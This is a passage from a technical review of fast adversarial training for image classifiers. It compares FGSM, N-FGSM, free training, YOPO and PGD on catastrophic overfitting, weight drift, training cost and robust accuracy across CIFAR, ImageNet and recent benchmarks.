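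The explanation still fails if we count only the step taken from the noisy image, where the attack computes its gradient. That step has length ε, the same as in plain FGSM, which collapses at 8/255. The amount of noise relative to the step seems to matter more than the total size of the perturbation. With noise up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, N-FGSM still reached 49.68%. It collapsed when the step grew to 1.5ε with the same noise, and lengthening the step without any noise gave zero robust accuracy.

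Shrinking the perturbation is therefore one way to avoid collapse at 8/255, but not the only way, and noise must also have another effect. The broader claim about linearity still holds. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found it distorted after FGSM training with either start, but close to linear after training with N-FGSM or gradient alignment. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss as a side effect.

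The random start may not have been necessary on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at perturbation limits of 2/255 or 4/255 even with plain FGSM, and de Jorge and colleagues got slightly higher robust accuracy from plain FGSM than from the random start at both limits. The two groups' results differ at 6/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, training collapsed after three epochs with the random start but not with plain FGSM, while de Jorge and colleagues saw a collapse only with plain FGSM. ImageNet training takes too much compute to repeat many times, so this difference could be due to chance.

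### Recovering from a collapse

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) questioned whether successful runs avoid the collapse. They trained a network with a random start for 30 epochs and tested it every 10 batches during the last five epochs. In a run that failed, robust accuracy dropped suddenly at around epoch 26 and never recovered. In a run that ended well, it also dropped suddenly but recovered within a few batches, so tests at the end of each epoch would have missed the drop.

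To check that recovery was the important part, they removed the random start and monitored robust accuracy on held-out images. Whenever accuracy dropped sharply, they trained on PGD examples for a few batches and then returned to plain FGSM. The network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time and ended up robust. Adding a random start made collapses much rarer, so it helps prevent them and may also help the network recover.

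Single-step training with a random start is not reliable over long runs. Li and colleagues trained this way on a conventional 100-epoch schedule with 25 different seeds, and every run had collapsed by epoch 70.

### Weight drift

The quick recoveries suggest that a collapsed network's weights are still close to robust ones. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined this by retraining with zero-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights and a running average that favours recent values.

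Between two of these checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout. (The averaged weights perform at chance unless their batch-normalisation statistics are recomputed.) Pan then moved in straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, even on the lines that ended at collapsed weights, where the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy. If the loss is almost flat in that direction, its gradient does little to push the weights back.

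The finer checkpoints also showed that the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks began to diverge 200–300 batches before robust accuracy fell. That warning is too short for a check at the end of each epoch to catch dependably. A check with a weak attack can also miss the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with 3-step PGD after the collapse was 86%, because the attack's few small steps did not escape the distorted region. The 5-step check worked for Wong and colleagues, but it may be only slightly stronger than necessary.

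Pan resets the current weights to the average when accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. The result is sensitive to this threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that is now a standard test. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and accuracy ended at 7.94%.

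The reset also fails for zero-start FGSM, the method in which Pan measured the drift. The averaged weights survive the first collapse but collapse too as training continues, and the reset only achieved 38.34%, about the same as keeping the best averaged weights. Pan instead applies the reset to a single-step method that needs more compute and has extra terms to keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs of that method collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. However, the reset triggered in only one of those last four runs, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the reset than it seems. A control that reset the weights in that run at a fixed epoch, with no detector, reached 49.99%, which is better evidence that the reset works.

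### The backdoor account, and how the explanations fit together

A backdoor is a response that an attacker trains into a network by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations come to act as triggers. In their account, each perturbation carries a pattern typical of the image's correct class, and the network learns to predict the class from that pattern. This develops the older idea of label leaking and would explain why accuracy on FGSM examples jumps during a collapse.

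Zhao and colleagues tested the idea at 16/255 by penalising perturbations that resembled the average for their class. Random-start training then stayed stable and reached 21.00% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.00% without the penalty. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights unusually far from their layer's average, and that penalising these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images also restored stable training, but they warn that collapse tends to return.

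Many different penalties prevent collapse, so the success of one is only modest evidence for the reasoning behind it. Some of Zhao and colleagues' measurements also fit their explanation poorly. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, though strong class patterns should have made them easy to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triggers are weak.

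In the same comparison, gradient alignment collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, where de Jorge and colleagues had found it stable. The strength of the penalty may be the reason, since they report that it needs adjusting for each limit. With a larger network, they could not find a good setting on a dataset of house numbers at 6/255 or above.

Most of these accounts can be true together. Gradient alignment describes how the loss around an image changes, weight drift describes how the weights reach that state, and the backdoor account describes how the network might then classify FGSM examples so well. Pan also found that the FGSM direction becomes useless during the drift. The recoveries Li and colleagues observed make sense if the robust weights are nearby. The accounts disagree somewhat about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect the outlying weights, but Pan found that restoring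 the most-changed fifth of the weight arrays recovered only a small part of the lost robustness. Both could still be right if the outliers are scattered across many layers.

The accounts disagree more seriously about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. Tramèr and colleagues held that a network can lower its loss by making FGSM harmless. Pan holds that the loss hardly changes and that the weights wander off a plateau. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a doubling of FGSM accuracy, which favours the first view, since a network that classifies twice as many training examples correctly should normally have a much lower loss. Pan's training also used strong label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect network, while uniform guessing gives 2.3. The loss therefore has little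 room to fall, which may explain part of its flatness. Pan also concedes that the drift in zero-start FGSM has a persistent direction, which random wandering would not produce.

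## How the methods compare in cost and accuracy

Wong and colleagues used FGSM with a random start to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in 6.34 minutes on one GPU. On the same hardware, the published code for free adversarial training and PGD-7 took 674 and 4,966 minutes, respectively. By these timings, FGSM with a random start is about 100 times as fast as free training and nearly 800 times as fast as PGD-7.

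Most of that lead has nothing to do with the choice of attack. The older programs trained a much larger network, on a long schedule, without mixed precision. Wong and colleagues also timed all three methods on the same small network with the same speed-ups, and the lead shrank to a factor of less than three:

| Training method | Epochs | Passes per batch | Passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
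| FGSM, random start | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.34 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8, published code | 205 | 1 | 205 | 674 |
| PGD-7, published code | 205 | 8 | 1,640 | 4,966 |

(Free training's 80 epochs are nominal: ten sweeps through the data with eight passes each.)

In the first three rows, one pass over the training set took about 13 seconds regardless of the method, so the differences in total time come almost entirely from the number of passes. 80 passes is 2.7 times as many as 30, and the measured times differ by a factor of about 2.8.

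The rest of the speed-up came from making passes over the training set faster and using fewer of them. With the published code, each pass took 180 to 200 seconds. For PGD-7, the smaller network and mixed precision made each pass about 14 times as fast, and the short schedule cut the number of passes by a factor of 20. Free training gained about as much per pass, but its schedule shrank only by a factor of 2.6. Wong and colleagues remark that it benefits less from the cyclic learning rate. It ended up needing as many passes in total as PGD-7, so it lost its one advantage over that method.

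The 45% target also favors FGSM. It matches the level reached in earlier work, but it is just below FGSM's best result in these experiments and well below PGD-7's. FGSM never reached 48%, so with that target there would have been no training time to report for it. The times also exclude the search for the shortest schedule, in which Wong and colleagues trained each method many times with schedules of different lengths.

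### Accuracy against PGD with the same recipe

The abstract of "Fast is Better than Free" describes FGSM with a random start as "as effective as PGD-based training". The longer runs in the same paper don't support this:

| Training method | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
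| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

PGD-7 took 5.7 times as long as FGSM. Its robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.4 points lower. The claim that FGSM matches PGD-7 is based on a different figure, the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7 in 2017.

Wong and colleagues note that the older figure comes from a different network and a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts. The published result for free training, 46.33%, also comes from a different network and a 20-step attack, but with 10 restarts. A stronger attack would probably lower both figures a little, which would make FGSM compare better. But the short cyclic schedule helped PGD-7 far more than that, raising its accuracy by about five points even on a smaller network and under the stronger attack.

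FGSM is more accurate than PGD-7 when training time is very short. It reached 46% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while PGD-7 needed 17.5 minutes to reach 45%. PGD-7 overtakes FGSM somewhere between 17 and 69 minutes. Extra training time helps FGSM little because it makes a collapse more likely.

### Free training and YOPO against the old baseline

Free training had established its own parity with PGD against the same 2017 network. Shafahi and colleagues trained wide 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD and 10 restarts:

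| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched PGD-7 in a seventh of the time, and five repeat runs varied by about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 62.13% on clean images and 25.88% under attack, compared with 59.87% and 22.76% for PGD-7.

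Free training's lead over PGD-7 under the old recipe is odd, because free training approximates PGD-7 with coarser attack steps and slightly outdated gradients. The most likely explanation is that the old recipe kept PGD-7 well below the accuracy it could reach. When Wong and colleagues trained both methods with the cyclic schedule, PGD-7 beat free training by 4.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own PGD baselines for YOPO, which runs most attack steps through the first layer only. They used a wide 34-layer network and tested it with 20-step PGD:

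| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10 and slightly more robust. Less than half of the speedup came from using fewer passes per batch. PGD-10 trained for 105 epochs at 11 passes per batch and YOPO-5-3 for 40 epochs at 5, so the fewer passes reduced computation by a factor of 2.2 and the shorter schedule by a factor of 2.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it uses the weight gradients from every pass. That may be right, but they describe 105 epochs for PGD only as common practice and don't report results for PGD trained for 40 epochs.

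YOPO-5-3's speed advantage over free training is less certain. Zhang and colleagues ran the public code for free training, which by default makes 205 passes per image, by Wong and colleagues' count. If they kept that default, the two methods made almost the same number of passes (YOPO-5-3 makes 200), and the difference between free training's 667 minutes and YOPO-5-3's 476 mostly reflects how fast the two programs run.

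In response to the accuracy comparison, Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that YOPO's results came from a larger network and batch size than their own, and that both raise robustness. With matched settings and m = 10, free training reached 48.03% accuracy, against YOPO's 47.98%. They gave no training time for that run.

Wong and colleagues cite YOPO but did not time it, and the two large reruns from 2026 discussed below leave it out. Zhang and colleagues tested YOPO on PreAct ResNet-18, which Wong and colleagues also used, but the two groups' training recipes differ too much for their results to rank YOPO against FGSM. YOPO-5-3 reached 44.72% under 20-step PGD, and FGSM with a random start reached 46.06% under a stronger attack, with almost the same clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' PGD-10 baseline reached only 41.61%, nine points below Wong and colleagues' PGD-7, and that gap is much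 larger than the one between YOPO and FGSM.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared FGSM only with free training. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on four graphics processors:

| Perturbation limit | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM, random start | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
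| 4/255 | FGSM, random start | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

The 52.20 hours are for free training without mixed precision. With it, free training took 38.76 hours, which makes FGSM 3.2 times as fast rather than 4.3. FGSM again saves time by making fewer passes, 30 per image compared with 92 for free training. An average pass over the data took roughly 25 minutes with both methods, because the small images early in FGSM's schedule offset the large ones at the end.

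FGSM training was faster than free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller limit and 5.0 points lower at the larger. FGSM's much shorter schedule, rather than the attack itself, may explain the difference. Wong and colleagues also tried free training with the whole fast recipe at 4/255, with m = 3. With the same compute as FGSM, it reached at most 27.81% robust accuracy, below both FGSM and free training on its original schedule. They caution that the recipe and free training may still be compatible, because they tuned the recipe for FGSM and did not search for settings that suit free training.

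Wong and colleagues trained no PGD network on ImageNet, so their paper doesn't show that FGSM matches PGD there. Shafahi and colleagues had trained one with a two-step attack at 4/255. It reached 64.13% clean accuracy and 36.35% under 50-step PGD, while their free-trained network reached 60.21% and 31.88%. Two-step PGD training took 174 hours, and free training took 50 hours. Under a near-identical attack, Wong and colleagues' FGSM network scored 30.28%. Even with only two steps, PGD on a conventional schedule therefore scored about six points higher than FGSM, although training took many times as long.

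Shafahi and colleagues considered their gap of 4.5 points slight, and noted that a larger network nearly closes it. A free-trained ResNet-152 reached 36.04% and took 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, which was still less time than two-step PGD took on the smaller network. However, a larger network also takes more compute every time someone uses it, and PGD training would presumably benefit from the extra size too.

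### The FastAT Benchmark

In all these comparisons, the training methods also differ in network, schedule or code. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026, to remove those differences. They reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with the same network, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and no extra data. They applied label smoothing and weight averaging (evaluating a running average of the weights) to every method. They ran three seeds per method and, from each run, kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images.

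The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with training times in seconds. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 8,109 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
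| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |

The fair comparison for the single-step methods is PGD with weight averaging, in the last row. The plain PGD row is misleading because it makes free training look equal to PGD on CIFAR-10 and N-FGSM look more than three points better, in less than a third of the time. Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD with and without it, so the plain row is presumably the one exception. The memory figures support this, because plain PGD used slightly less memory than PGD with averaging or FGSM, as it would if it stored no second copy of the weights.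 Averaging added about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10 and lengthened training by only 1%.

FGSM with a random start is 7.4 points behind that row on CIFAR-10 and takes about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy varied widely between runs, probably because of catastrophic overfitting. If two of the three runs scored the same and the third scored lower, the mean and spread imply about 47% for the first two and 36% for the third. The third would then be close to the 37.28% of FGSM with a zero start, which reliably collapses at this limit and scores above zero here only because Pan and Yao kept a checkpoint from before the collapse. On this reading, FGSM with a random start beats free training when it works, but it doesn't work reliably.

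N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and skips the clipping, takes the same time to train as FGSM with a random start and is more accurate on all three datasets. More elaborate single-step methods come even closer to PGD's accuracy. LIET, which Pan helped to develop and which removes label information during training, reached 49.99% on CIFAR-10 in 2,605 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored 19.88%, matching PGD in less than half the time.

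### How often each method collapses

The rerun by Teymourian and colleagues, published with their method SORA in 2026, gives a clearer view of the failures. They followed Wong and colleagues' training setup and varied the network. They kept each method's recommended settings fixed instead of tuning them for every network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds was:

| Network | FGSM, random start | Free, m = 8 | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
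|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 42.23 ± 0.13% | 43.95 ± 0.23% | 42.30 ± 0.32% | 46.15 ± 0.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 42.10 ± 0.39% | 43.96 ± 0.31% | 42.24 ± 0.40% | 46.46 ± 0.17% |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 42.09 ± 0.41% | 43.93 ± 0.23% | 42.72 ± 0.16% | 46.42 ± 0.47% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 44.28 ± 0.03% | 45.26 ± 0.19% | 42.69 ± 0.41% | 47.17 ± 0.61% |

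The results in the first row are for Wong and colleagues' own network and confirm those of their longer runs. FGSM training with a random start scores the same as free training and about four points below PGD training. All the scores are four or five points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, but the ranking is the same.

FGSM with a random start is unreliable on the other three networks. The mean and spread for ResNet-18 are consistent with one run at about 42% and two at zero, and those for SENet-18 are consistent with two successful runs out of three. ResNet-18 differs from PreAct ResNet-18 mainly in the order of operations inside each block, so a small design choice can determine whether the method works.

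FGSM with a random start did worse on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.00% on three of the four networks and 5.71% on the fourth. Free training scored between 19% and 21%, N-FGSM between 21% and 24%, and PGD-10 between 22% and 25%. The FastAT Benchmark reports 21.42% for FGSM with a random start, but Pan and Yao used the best checkpoint, so a run that later collapsed would have kept its earlier accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues give no Tiny-ImageNet results for free training or PGD-10. On that dataset, FGSM with a random start reached 14.95% on PreAct ResNet-18, compared with 15.77% for N-FGSM, but scored zero on ResNet-18 and WideResNet.

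N-FGSM did poorly on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue. Its accuracy with PreAct ResNet-18 fell to 1.90%, compared with 31.62% for free training and 50.70% for PGD-10. SORA, which adapts the size of the attack step to the curvature of the loss, reached 35.54%. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings using PathMNIST, which gives SORA some advantage there, though they also report searching for better N-FGSM settings and finding none that worked well.

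Free training, which faster methods seemed to have made obsolete, never collapsed in the twelve combinations of dataset and network that Teymourian and colleagues tested. FGSM with a random start avoided collapse on all three seeds in only one of the twelve. Two-step PGD never collapsed either, and it needs only one more pass per batch than FGSM (3 instead of 2). Its robust accuracy was one to three points lower than N-FGSM's on CIFAR-10, but on PathMNIST with PreAct ResNet-18 it reached 40.84%, higher than any single-step method.
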